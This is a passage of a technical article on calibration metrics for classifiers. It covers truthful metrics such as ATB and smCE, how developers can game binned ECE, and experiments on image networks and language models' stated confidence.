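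These rates leave out constants, which can matter more than the exponents at realistic sample sizes. If the constants were equal, SCDL's proven rate would overtake that of binned ECE only at about 24 million cases. In the simulation, SCDL was already lower than binned ECE at 1,000 cases. For the best-fitting model, the values were 0.016 and 0.043. But the guarantee multiplies SCDL by four and binned ECE by two, so the bounds on regret are closer, at 0.064 and 0.086.

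### A clinic or bank with a fixed cutoff

Rounding predictions or adding noise to them makes sense only if users are free to change how they act on a prediction. Suppose a clinical rule requires treatment once the predicted risk reaches 10%. Random rounding to sixteenths would turn a prediction of 11% into either 6.25% or 12.5%, and 24% of patients with that prediction would go untreated despite the rule. Two patients with identical records could also receive different care. Similarly, a bank that must refuse loans above a 20% predicted risk of default would struggle to explain why it accepted one applicant at 21% and refused another. Noise of ±7 percentage points would be worse, since it could change the decision for anyone within 7 points of the cutoff.

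Rounding down is easier to defend, because equal predictions stay equal. Bairaktari and colleagues note that a version of SCDL with this kind of rounding keeps the guarantees on regret and estimation and loses only stability. On a grid of sixteenths, a patient at 11% would become 6.25%, so the clinic's 10% cutoff would in effect be 12.5%. A grid of twentieths includes 10%, so rounding down on it changes no decisions at that cutoff. The guarantee holds for any grid chosen in advance, with the grid's spacing added to the loss.

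But rounding can't protect anyone if it changes no decisions. B's predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 round down to 7/16 and 8/16, and a clinician who treats at 0.5 or above still gets every patient wrong. The protection has to come from the metric instead, and it does, because rounding down raises B's SCDL from 0.075 to 0.375, above A's 0.19. A metric that can jump, such as this version of SCDL or the cutoff error, therefore suits a fixed cutoff better than one that is stable only because users are supposed to blur their decisions.

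An approver who knows the one cutoff that matters can also check the model directly at that cutoff. If the rule is to treat at 10%, at least 10% of the treated patients should turn out to have the disease, and at most 10% of the untreated patients should. If either frequency is on the wrong side of 10%, the size of the gap times the share of patients in that group is the swap regret, in the clinician's units of loss. Both frequencies are simple averages that a finite sample can estimate. At a cutoff of 0.5, model A passes and model B fails as badly as possible, because none of the treated patients have the disease and all of the untreated ones do. The check covers only one cutoff, so a developer who sells the same model to clinics with different rules would have to repeat it for each rule or use a metric that covers them all.

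## The case for metrics that reward truthful predictions

All the metrics so far, including the check at a single cutoff, evaluate a fixed model. But a developer who needs a score below some limit can change the model to get one. If the metric isn't truthful, this can mean replacing a model that predicts each patient's true probability of disease with a worse one that meets the limit. Hartline and colleagues note that even a doctor has a reason to misreport their estimate of a tumour risk when judged by an untruthful metric.

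### Four ways to lower a reading

The simplest trick is to predict the same probability for everyone. In Hartline and colleagues' example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the test has 2,000 patients. A truthful model gives each patient a different prediction, so ECE computed on the sample without bins compares each prediction with a single outcome, which is 0 or 1. Every gap is at least 1/3, and the average is about 0.48. A constant prediction of 0.5 has only one gap, between 0.5 and the fraction of test patients who have the disease, and chance makes that gap about 0.009. Even a constant prediction of 0.8, which is badly miscalibrated, gets an ECE of only about 0.30 and so scores better than the truthful model.

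Bins shrink this advantage but don't remove it. Lu and colleagues point out that with m bins and n cases, a truthful model's reading is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, while a constant's is of order $1/\sqrt n$. This also makes it worthwhile to coarsen the outputs, which is the second trick. The table gives expected readings for the 2,000 patients:

| Predictions | ECE without bins | ECE with 15 equal-width bins | Brier score |
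|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.48 | 0.020 | 0.241 |
| Only 5/12 or 7/12 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.243 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.250 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated. Each row contains less information than the one above it and has a lower ECE. An approval limit of 0.015 on binned ECE would usually reject the true probabilities and accept the constant prediction.

A developer can also choose the bins after seeing the results. Depending on the bins, the binned ECE for the ten patients used earlier was 0.06, 0.10 or 0.31, and model A's was either 0.49 or 0. The bins can depend on the results even when nobody cheats, since the monotone sweep uses the outcomes to set the number of bins, and it gave model B a perfect score.

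The fourth trick is to recalibrate on the test data. A developer who knows the outcomes can replace every prediction with the fraction of test patients who have the disease, which brings ECE, smCE and dCE on that sample to zero. Replacing each prediction with the outcome frequency in its bin is harder to notice and brings binned ECE to zero. No metric, truthful or not, can prevent this, because a developer who copies the outcomes into the predictions also gets a perfect Brier score. The approver therefore has to keep the outcomes secret until the predictions are final.

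### Why averaging never raises the reading

Replacing every prediction with the average also games smCE and dCE, and does so on every sample, not just in expectation. Let $\bar v$ be the average prediction and $\bar y$ the fraction of test patients with the disease. If every patient gets the prediction $\bar v$, ECE, smCE and dCE all equal $|\bar v-\bar y|$.

No other predictions with the same average can have a lower reading, because all four metrics are at least $|\bar v-\bar y|$. ECE is the average size of the gaps, which is at least the size of the average gap. For smCE, the auditor earns $|\bar v-\bar y|$ by staking either 1 on every patient or −1 on every patient. For dCE, calibrated predictions must average $\bar y$, so the predictions must move by at least $|\bar v-\bar y|$ on average to become calibrated. The cutoff error has the same lower bound because its interval can include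 every prediction.

The incentive to predict untruthfully varies a great deal. Hartline and colleagues consider two patients with true probabilities of 25% and 75%. The expected smCE is 0.234 for predicting the true probabilities and 0.188 for predicting 50% for both. With more patients, both values and the gap between them shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The lower version of dCE behaves the same way because it is always within a factor of 2 of smCE. With unbinned ECE, however, the truthful model stays at 0.48 no matter how large the sample is. Hartline and colleagues therefore regard smCE as approximately truthful in this kind of test, where the developer fixes all the predictions before seeing any outcomes.

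### Tests that reveal one outcome at a time

A weather forecaster learns whether it rained today before forecasting tomorrow. In a sequential test like this, a forecaster can use later forecasts to offset earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* gives an example with a repeating pattern of three events, such as days of weather. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet.

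Suppose that in every three-day block, the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this predicts a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of rain. Over 3,000 days, the fraction of wet days among the 1,000 forecasts of 50% will differ from one half by about 0.013 by chance. A dishonest forecaster can avoid this error by claiming to be unsure about days whose weather they know. If the first day is wet, they forecast 50% again on the second day, and if it is dry, they forecast 50% on the third. Every block then has one wet day and one dry day with a forecast of 50%, so calibration is perfect.

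The paper proves that this problem arises whenever the events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In that case, honest forecasts have a total smooth calibration error (smCE) of order at least √T over T events, while some dishonest strategy keeps the total to at most a power of log T. The paper's remedy is to compute smCE on a random subset that includes each forecast with probability 1/2. A forecaster who doesn't know which past errors will count can't reliably cancel them. Under this metric, honest forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest any strategy can achieve.

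### Decision guarantees in sequential tests

This remedy doesn't bound the harm to people who act on the forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proves that in sequential tests no metric can both bound this harm and be truthful, under the following conditions.

The metric assigns a total error between 0 and T to a sequence of T forecasts. It has a decision guarantee, meaning that this error is always at least a constant multiple of the U-calibration error, which measures what users lose compared with always taking the best single action. It is also complete, meaning here that forecasting 50% for T fair coin tosses has an expected error of order f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. For any metric with both properties, some sequence of events gives honest forecasts an expected error proportional to T, while some dishonest forecasts have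 an expected error of only order f(T).

The proof constructs the events by a kind of binary search. The first event has a probability of 1/2. Each later event is slightly more likely than the one before it if that one happened, and slightly less likely if it didn't. Each change is half the size of the previous one, so later changes can never undo an earlier one. The probabilities approach a value c, and the events that happened are exactly those with a probability below c.

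A user with a cutoff of c who trusts the honest forecasts therefore gets every decision wrong. In hindsight, the true probabilities look just like model B. A metric with a decision guarantee has to give the true probabilities a very poor score, even though forecasting 50% every time would score as having only sampling error.

This example does not describe any hospital's patients, since by the fiftieth event the changes are smaller than one part in $10^{15}$, and each probability depends on all the earlier outcomes. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if random noise of size $c$ disturbs each probability. They define the step calibration error by taking the net error of all forecasts at or below a threshold and choosing the threshold that makes it largest. They compute this error on a random subset of the forecasts. Honest forecasts then score within a factor of order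 $\sqrt{\log(1/c)}$ of the best possible score, apart from a small added term. When the outcomes are independent, the factor is a constant and no noise is needed. Apart from the random subset, this metric is nearly the same as the cutoff error. The cutoff error is between one and two times the step error divided by the number of cases, because any interval of predictions is the difference between two ranges that start at zero.

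Qiao and Zhao also find that U-calibration rewards hedging, even when the outcomes are independent. Suppose half of the patients have a 20% risk and half have an 80% risk. If the model predicts these risks honestly, chance may push the observed frequency in the first group to 21%, and a clinician with a cutoff of 20.5% then regrets trusting the model. If the model instead predicts 40% and 60%, the frequency would have to rise from about 20% to above 40% to cause this regret, which almost never happens in a large sample. But a clinician with a cutoff of 30% then treats the low-risk patients needlessly. U-calibration doesn't penalize this, because treating everyone is also the best single action for that clinician.

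### The averaged two-bin error

In a batch test, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues' averaged two-bin error (ATB) splits the predictions at a random point q between 0 and 1, adds up the errors on each side, and squares the two totals:

$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i:\,v_i<q}(v_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i:\,v_i\ge q}(v_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right].$$

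Here $v_i$ is the prediction for patient $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome. For the ten patients, ATB is 0.0048. Almost half of this comes from split points between 0.35 and 0.65, where the errors total −0.80 for the six patients below the split and 0.20 for the four above it.

ATB is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. For a fixed split, the expected squared total on one side is the square of the net bias there plus the sum of the variances $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is patient i's true probability. True predictions have no bias. The variances on the two sides always add up to the same number, so a developer can't reduce them by moving patients across the split. Hartline and colleagues write this as

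$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}(v,y)]=\mathrm{ATB}(v,p)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i),$$

where ATB(v, p) uses the true probabilities in place of the outcomes. Only this first term depends on the predictions, and it is zero when they are true.

The usual squared version of binned ECE also divides each bin's squared total by the number of patients in the bin. Every occupied bin then adds roughly the same noise, whatever its size, so merging five bins into one removes about four-fifths of their noise. With equal-count bins, the divisor is the same for every bin, and the squared version becomes truthful if the number of bins is fixed in advance.

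The formula also gives an average ATB of 0.0148 for the case where the predictions for all ten patients are exactly right. The actual reading of 0.0048 is below that average, so it is no evidence of miscalibration.

The guarantee applies only to the average over possible outcomes, so untruthful predictions can still score better on a particular sample. Giving all ten patients the average prediction of 0.44 lowers ATB from 0.0048 to 0.0036. Averaging predictions over the tested patients does not worsen expected ATB either. For the two patients with true probabilities of 25% and 75%, Hartline and colleagues' table shows an expected ATB of 0.094 both for the true probabilities and for predicting 50% twice.

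Truthful predictions do strictly better if the developer has to commit to a model before the patients are sampled. But the advantage is small. It follows from Hartline and colleagues' proof that the expected reading on n patients is

$$\frac{\text{Brier score}}{n}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\mathrm{ATB}_{\text{population}}.$$

For a calibrated model, the second term is zero. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected ATB on 2,000 patients is 0.000120 for the true probabilities and 0.000125 for the constant prediction. This difference is nearly 40 times smaller than the chance variation in a single ATB measurement, so although ATB removes the reward for discarding information, it hardly penalizes doing so.

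As a measure of distance, ATB is closely related to smCE. Hartline and colleagues prove that

$$\tfrac29\,\mathrm{smCE}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{ATB}\;\le\;6\,\mathrm{smCE},$$

and that a version with absolute values instead of squares is between 2/3 and 6 times smCE. It is surprising that two bins are enough, since errors in opposite directions cancel in wide bins. The random split makes up for this. An auditor's slowly varying betting plan is a combination of simple plans that switch between −1 and 1 at a single point, and q covers all the possible switching points.

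Because ATB tracks distance from calibration, it doesn't flag bad decisions. For model A, the errors cancel unless q falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which has a probability of 0.02. The net error on each side is then 0.245, so ATB is 0.02 × 2 × 0.245² = 0.0024. For model B it is 0.0026. The next table compares ATB with the Brier score for these and other models of the same scans:

| Prediction for healthy scans | Prediction for diseased scans | ATB | Brier score |
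|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.49 (model A) | 0.51 | 0.0024 | 0.240 |
| 0.51 (model B) | 0.49 | 0.0026 | 0.260 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.0185 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table also shows that a truthful metric can get worse as predictions move closer to the truth. No predictions get a lower ATB than the truth, but if a developer starts from the constant 0.5 and gradually learns to tell the scans apart, ATB rises until the predictions reach 1/3 and 2/3, and only then falls. Any calibration metric has to give both ends of this path a reading near zero and the miscalibrated middle a higher one, whereas the Brier score improves all the way. Hartline and colleagues discuss a similar path, through predictions of 25% and 75%, to explain why a truthful calibration metric had seemed impossible.

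### Truthful errors for more than two answers

Lu and colleagues extend the variance argument to classifiers with several possible answers. For a classifier of five tumour grades, they calculate a classwise error by sorting the patients into bins by the probability the model gave to one grade, adding up the errors in each bin, squaring the totals, and dividing the sum of the squares by n². They repeat this for each grade and average the five results. A second version treats the five probabilities as a vector and squares the length of each bin's total error, which measures calibration on all the grades jointly. Both versions are truthful with any binning rule that doesn't use the outcomes, a condition that rules out the monotone sweep.

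Top-label confidence needs a correction because the model's prediction determines which answer is checked. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of grade III, a 30% chance of grade IV and a 20% chance of grade I. A truthful model picks grade III with confidence 0.5. Its expected squared error is the variance of a fair coin toss divided by n, or 0.25/n. A model that gives each of the five grades 20%, with ties going to grade I, picks grade I with confidence 0.2. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its expected error is only 0.16/n, because an answer that is right 20% of the time varies less in correctness than one that is right half the time.

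Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{B}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}(c_i-z_i)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct. The truthful model now has an expected error of 0.75/n and the other model has 0.96/n. The added term is never more than 1/n, so it hardly affects the reading on a large sample.

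For calibrated models, the expected classwise error is the Brier score divided by n and by the number of classes. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if one calibrated model is at least as informative as another for every possible decision, its expected truthful error is no higher. They use this to explain why truthful errors ranked image classifiers more consistently than standard calibration errors did when they changed the number of bins. For models that aren't calibrated, the ranking is guaranteed only when the miscalibration is small compared with the difference in information. They warn that this condition may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

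### Proper scores and their calibration component

Forecasters had an older way to reward truthful predictions, which was to judge them by a proper scoring rule. The score can be split to show how much of it is due to miscalibration. Let q be the true frequency of disease among patients who get the same prediction f(X). The Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-q)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big].$$

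The first part is squared ECE. The second is the score the model would have if every prediction were replaced with q.

Take the model from the definition of ECE, which predicts 0.2 for half of its patients, 30% of whom have the disease, and correctly predicts 0.7 for the other half:

| | Calibration part | Remaining part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.005 | 0.210 | 0.215 |
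| Recalibrated to 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Honest recalibration and always predicting the base rate both remove the calibration part of the score. The total score distinguishes them, because switching from the model to the constant base rate lowers the calibration part by 0.005 but raises the information part by 0.040. Allan Murphy's 1973 version of the decomposition splits the information part into the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25, minus the variance of q between groups, which is 0.04 for the model and zero for the constant.

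Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show how easily the base-rate trick works on a real classifier. They took a popular image model with an accuracy of 85% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and then gave that number as the confidence for every answer on the other 40,000. The answers themselves didn't change. They compared this with temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all the predictions more or less extreme by adjusting a single number:

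| | Accuracy | Binned ECE | SmoothECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

Log loss, another strictly proper score, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Anyone who saw only accuracy and ECE would pick the constant as the best model by far. Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that report little or nothing beyond those two metrics, but don't dispute the papers' findings.

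The jump in log loss exaggerates the harm from the constant confidence itself. To calculate log loss, Chidambaram and Ge had to give the other 999 classes some probability, and they divided the remainder equally, which accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.45 increase. The equal split also adds a penalty to the Brier score. Both scores still reveal the trick, though, and Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score next to a calibration metric. They prove a decomposition like the one above for a family of scores that includes log loss, and argue that the calibration metric should be the calibration term from the reported score's own decomposition.

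### Hard and easy tasks

The main objection to using the total score is that it mixes calibration with the difficulty of the task. Suppose half of the patients at one hospital have a 5% risk and half have a 95% risk, while at a second hospital the risks are 40% and 60%. A model that predicts 20% and 80% at the first hospital is off by 15 percentage points for everyone, but its Brier score is 0.07. A model that predicts the exact risks at the second hospital has a Brier score of 0.24. An approval limit of 0.10 would accept the first model and reject the second. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* excludes proper scores from its list of complete calibration metrics for this reason.

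The objection doesn't apply when the approver compares two models on the same patients, because the difficulty is the same for both. It matters when a regulator sets one limit for many tasks. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) proposes dividing the total score by the score of the best constant prediction. The first hospital's model then gets 0.28 and the second's gets 0.96, which shows how much each improves on always predicting the base rate. These scores still don't show that the second model is perfect and the first isn't, because no model could do better than 0.96 at the second hospital.

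Separating out the calibration part would show this, but that part is squared ECE, which is still hard to estimate. The predictions for the ten patients have a Brier score of 0.162, which doesn't depend on the choice of bins. With two equal-width bins, the estimated calibration part is 0.012 and the remaining part is 0.208. These add up to 0.220 rather than 0.162 because binning discards the differences between predictions in the same bin. With a separate bin for each patient, the estimated calibration part is the whole 0.162.

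Ferrer and Ramos avoid bins by defining *calibration loss* as how much recalibrating the model improves a proper score. They argue that calibration loss is a useful diagnostic for developers, but that only the total score should decide which model's probabilities are better. A model that always predicts the base rate has no calibration loss, so it would pass a limit on calibration loss alone.

Calibration loss also depends on which corrections are allowed. Isotonic regression, which can't reverse the order of the predictions, makes model A perfect and improves its Brier score by 0.24. The best it can do for model B is a constant prediction of 0.5, which improves the score by only 0.01. By this measure, B looks far better calibrated than A, even though B gets every decision wrong at a cutoff of 0.5 and A gets every decision right. The total Brier scores rank them correctly, with A at 0.240,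 the constant at 0.250 and B at 0.260, but an approver could easily overlook such small margins.

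## Whether the metric changes the verdict on real neural networks

Theorists devised models like A and B to make metrics disagree, so such models don't show how often metrics disagree on networks trained for real tasks. In experiments on trained networks, changing the metric or the number of bins often reverses a comparison between two networks with similar errors, but rarely does so when their errors are far apart. Such a change can also move a single network across an approval limit.

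According to Lu and colleagues, Nixon and colleagues (2019) and Minderer and colleagues (2021) observed that changing only the number of bins can reverse the relationship between calibration and accuracy. Lu and colleagues also report that Minderer and colleagues found that different bin counts could lead to opposite conclusions about which models were better calibrated. Newer experiments help explain when this happens.

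### Twelve ways to train one network

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on three standard sets of small images: SVHN (house numbers, about 26,000 test images), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object, 10,000 test images) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object, 10,000 test images). They compared ordinary training with eleven methods meant to improve calibration, including their own, which trains the correction together with the network but at a slower rate. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and measured calibration with 10, 15, 100 and 500 bins.

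They warn that the ranking of methods can change with the number of bins. How much it changes depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, the order of all twelve methods is identical at all four bin counts, judged by the root-mean-square version of binned ECE. The methods are far apart there, with errors from 3 to 50 percentage points at ten bins. On CIFAR-10, the same four methods always come first and ordinary training always comes last, but the seven in between change places. Their errors at ten bins are all between 6.5 and 7.3 points. Here are half of the twelve methods, with root-mean-square errors in percentage points:

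| CIFAR-10 | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins | 500 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix scaling | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Joint training with label smoothing | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Two-stage training | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Label smoothing | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary training | 9.0 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the right answer a probability slightly below 100%, changes rank the most. It ranks 11th of the twelve methods with 10 bins, 7th with 15 and 5th with 500. It is also the only method whose calibration error falls when the number of bins rises from 10 to 15.

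Bin boundaries probably explain this, if the bins have equal widths. With ten classes and the amount of smoothing used here, the usual target for the correct class is 0.91, so many predictions should cluster around that number. Ten bins put a boundary at 0.90, which splits the cluster. With 15 bins, the nearest boundaries are at 0.867 and 0.933, so most of the cluster falls in one bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel. For model A, the ten-bin boundary at 0.5 has the same effect as the one at 0.90.

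Approval limits show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.05 on ordinary binned ECE, the ordinarily trained network fails and matrix scaling passes at every bin count. Joint training with label smoothing scores 0.049 with 10 bins and 0.051 with 15, both common settings, so whether it passes depends on which one the approver uses.

Finer bins affect small errors much more than large ones. When the number of bins increases from 10 to 500, the binned ECE of the ordinarily trained network rises from 0.074 to 0.079, while that of matrix scaling rises fivefold, from 0.007 to 0.037. To see why, suppose 10,000 images fall evenly into 500 bins of 20. If a network is right 65% of the time and overconfident by 0.26 in every bin, chance makes the measured gap between confidence and accuracy larger in some bins and smaller in others, and the average stays at about 0.26. If a network is right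 90% of the time and overconfident by only 0.01, chance makes many of the gaps negative. Because ECE uses absolute values, these don't cancel the positive gaps, and the average is about 0.05.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Matrix scaling has the highest maximum error of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 bins, at 70 percentage points, although it has the lowest root-mean-square error at every bin count. A few wrong answers in a nearly empty bin can produce such a gap, so the maximum error depends heavily on the bins with the fewest cases. The cutoff error is also based on the worst range of predictions, but it avoids this problem by weighting each range by its share of cases.

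### Thousands of versions of one network

Lu and colleagues found the most dramatic reversal. They fine-tuned nine image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and saved a copy of each, called a checkpoint, after every pass through the training data. They applied temperature scaling to every checkpoint using 5,000 validation images and measured calibration on another 5,000. They did this for 40 training runs of one small network, MobileNetV3-Small, on different amounts of data.

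The next table shows how closely each calibration metric's ranking of the checkpoints matches their ranking by share of wrong answers. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric and networks compared | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one architecture | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| ECE, nine architectures | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
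| Corrected confidence error, one architecture | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Classwise error, one architecture | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The more accurate checkpoints of the small network are better calibrated when ECE is computed with 2,000 bins, but slightly worse calibrated when it is computed with five. The published margins of error, about ±0.03, make this reversal look more certain than it is. They are about what 3,500 independent checkpoints would give, but the checkpoints come from only 40 runs, and neighbouring ones in a run are nearly the same network.

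The two ends of the table measure different things. With 2,000 bins for 5,000 images, a bin holds 2.5 images on average. In the extreme case of one image per bin, a perfectly calibrated prediction of c has an expected gap of

$$c(1-c)+(1-c)c=2c(1-c),$$

because the outcome is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. This is 0.48 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.18 for a confidence of 0.9. A network that is calibrated and usually confident therefore gets a much lower ECE than one that is calibrated and often unsure. ECE with 2,000 bins is mostly a measure of accuracy, which explains why it tracks the share of wrong answers so closely. With five bins of 1,000 images, chance contributes only about 0.01, and most of the rest is real miscalibration that doesn't cancel within the bins.

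Lu and colleagues regard the reversal as an artefact of using a metric that isn't truthful. Their classwise error supports this view, since its rankings with 5 and 20 bins have a correlation of 0.997. But for calibrated models this error is proportional to the Brier score, so its rankings are stable largely because they are rankings by Brier score. A developer who used it to compare the calibration of two checkpoints would mostly be comparing their accuracy.

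The corrected confidence error, their truthful metric for top-label confidence, is less stable. Its correlation with the share of wrong answers drops from nearly 1 to 0.27. If a calibrated network's confidence is usually about 0.7, its expected error on 5,000 images is about 0.0001. A consistent overconfidence of just over two percentage points doubles that error with five bins but adds less than 1% with 2,000 bins. Even the small calibration errors that remain after temperature scaling can therefore affect the ranking when the bins are wide.

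ECE doesn't reverse its ranking when the comparison covers all nine architectures. Its correlation with the error rate stays at 0.60 or more, and the rankings with 5 and 20 bins correlate at 0.84. So a hospital choosing between different networks is less exposed to this problem than a developer choosing between checkpoints of the same network.

### Why smoothing made no difference on other networks

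Chidambaram and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the choice of metric had almost no effect. They used three published classifiers for each CIFAR dataset and six kinds of classifier for ImageNet, including ResNets and a vision transformer. They compared binned ECE, logit-smoothed ECE and SmoothECE on each classifier's top-label confidence. They used 1 bin, then 10 to 100 bins in steps of 10, and narrowed the noise in logit-smoothed ECE as the number of bins increased.

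On the CIFAR sets, binned ECE barely changed with the number of bins, logit-smoothed ECE stayed close to it, and both always ranked the same network as best calibrated. On ImageNet, all three metrics gave nearly identical values for every network. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the jumps in ECE may not matter in practice, though they don't consider their evaluation comprehensive.

Their settings included a single bin, which helps to explain the agreement. With one bin, ECE is the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, so errors in opposite directions cancel completely. If using 100 bins hardly raises the figure, few errors cancelled in the single bin, and the network must be overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere.

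For such a network, most of the metrics have to agree. Let μ be binned ECE, smCE, dCE, the cutoff error or SmoothECE. On a whole population,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)-Y]\,\big|\;\le\;\mu(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}(f),$$

where ECE is the exact version. The left side is the size of the average error and the right side is the average size of the error at each prediction. Both limits came up above for most of these metrics. They hold for SmoothECE too, because its bell curves each have an area of 1, so smoothing spreads the errors out without changing their total.

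If a network is overconfident in every prediction, the two sides are equal. All five metrics then give the same number, so the approver's choice of metric doesn't matter.

None of these three teams measured smCE or dCE, but we can estimate both from binned ECE. With 100 bins of equal width, neither can exceed binned ECE by more than the bin width of 0.01. (For smCE, this is because the auditor's stake can't vary by more than 0.01 within a bin.) On the published CIFAR networks, both must therefore lie between the one-bin ECE and the 100-bin ECE plus 0.01, apart from sampling error. Since the one-bin and 100-bin ECEs were nearly the same, smCE and dCE would have been close to ECE.

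By contrast, Model A has an average error of 0 and an exact ECE of 0.49, so the inequality hardly restricts the metrics.

Different metrics can give different verdicts on a recalibrated network. Temperature scaling removes most of a network's general overconfidence, but the remaining errors tend to go in different directions at different levels of confidence. These errors largely cancel, so the average error is close to zero while exact ECE may not be.

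The two studies of CIFAR-100 probably reached different conclusions mainly because Chidambaram and colleagues used the networks as published, while Lu and colleagues recalibrated every checkpoint before comparing them. Lu and colleagues also compared networks that were much more alike, and used up to 2,000 bins with half as many test images. Kumar and colleagues found a classifier whose error at least doubled with finer bins. This fits the recalibration explanation, since they also studied recalibrated models.

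Recalibration doesn't always make the metrics diverge. In Chidambaram and Ge's comparison on ImageNet, binned ECE and SmoothECE agreed before and after temperature scaling. But a developer who wants approval will usually recalibrate the model first, so the agreement on networks that haven't been recalibrated is weak evidence that the metrics will agree on the models approvers are likely to see.

### Language models that state a percentage

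Language models add a different complication because they use very few different percentages when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects), a set of mathematics problems, and a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

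They then varied the bins for two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 1,000 MMLU questions. They also repeated the test with confidence scales that had fewer steps, such as 0 to 20:

| Confidence scale | Bins | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 10, equal width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 0–100 | 15, equal width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 0–100 | 20, equal width | 0.102 | 0.145 |
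| 0–100 | 10, equal count | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| 0–20 | 10, equal width | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 0–20 | 10, equal count | 0.048 | 0.075 |

Dai and Wang say GPT-5.2's ECE changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but the figures in their table differ by 24%. The paper has other small inconsistencies, such as listing GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU as 0.082 in this table and 0.07 elsewhere.

GPT-5.2 has a lower ECE than Llama 4 Maverick in every row. But if one developer used equal-count bins and the other used equal-width bins, Llama would have the lower ECE, at 0.078 against 0.082. With a limit of 0.10, GPT-5.2 would pass with 10 or 15 bins and fail with 20.

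The choice of bins also affects the paper's recommendation to use a scale from 0 to 20. The shorter scale lowers GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.028 with ten equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with equal-count bins. It ranks first either way, but the second difference is too small to mean much with 1,000 questions. Dai and Wang also found that the shorter scale made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, a finding that doesn't depend on bins.

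They attribute the instability of ECE to clustering, since moving a bin boundary can shift hundreds of replies at once, but this can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 replied "95" on MMLU, it was right 89% of the time, so that reply is overconfident. A reply of "100" can't be underconfident, so ECE is the same whether or not these two replies share a bin. The changes in ECE must therefore involve other replies, some of which are underconfident.

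The table implies that at least a quarter of GPT-5.2's measured error runs in the opposite direction from the rest. Any set of bins gives an ECE at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so that gap is at most 0.051. Giving every stated number its own bin can't produce a lower ECE than 20 equal-width bins, so it would give at least 0.102. The gap is therefore at most half of the total error, and the remainder must cancel out, with equal amounts in each direction. Some of the opposing error is chance, because a perfectly calibrated model with a similar spread of replies would show an error of roughly 0.03 on 1,000 questions.

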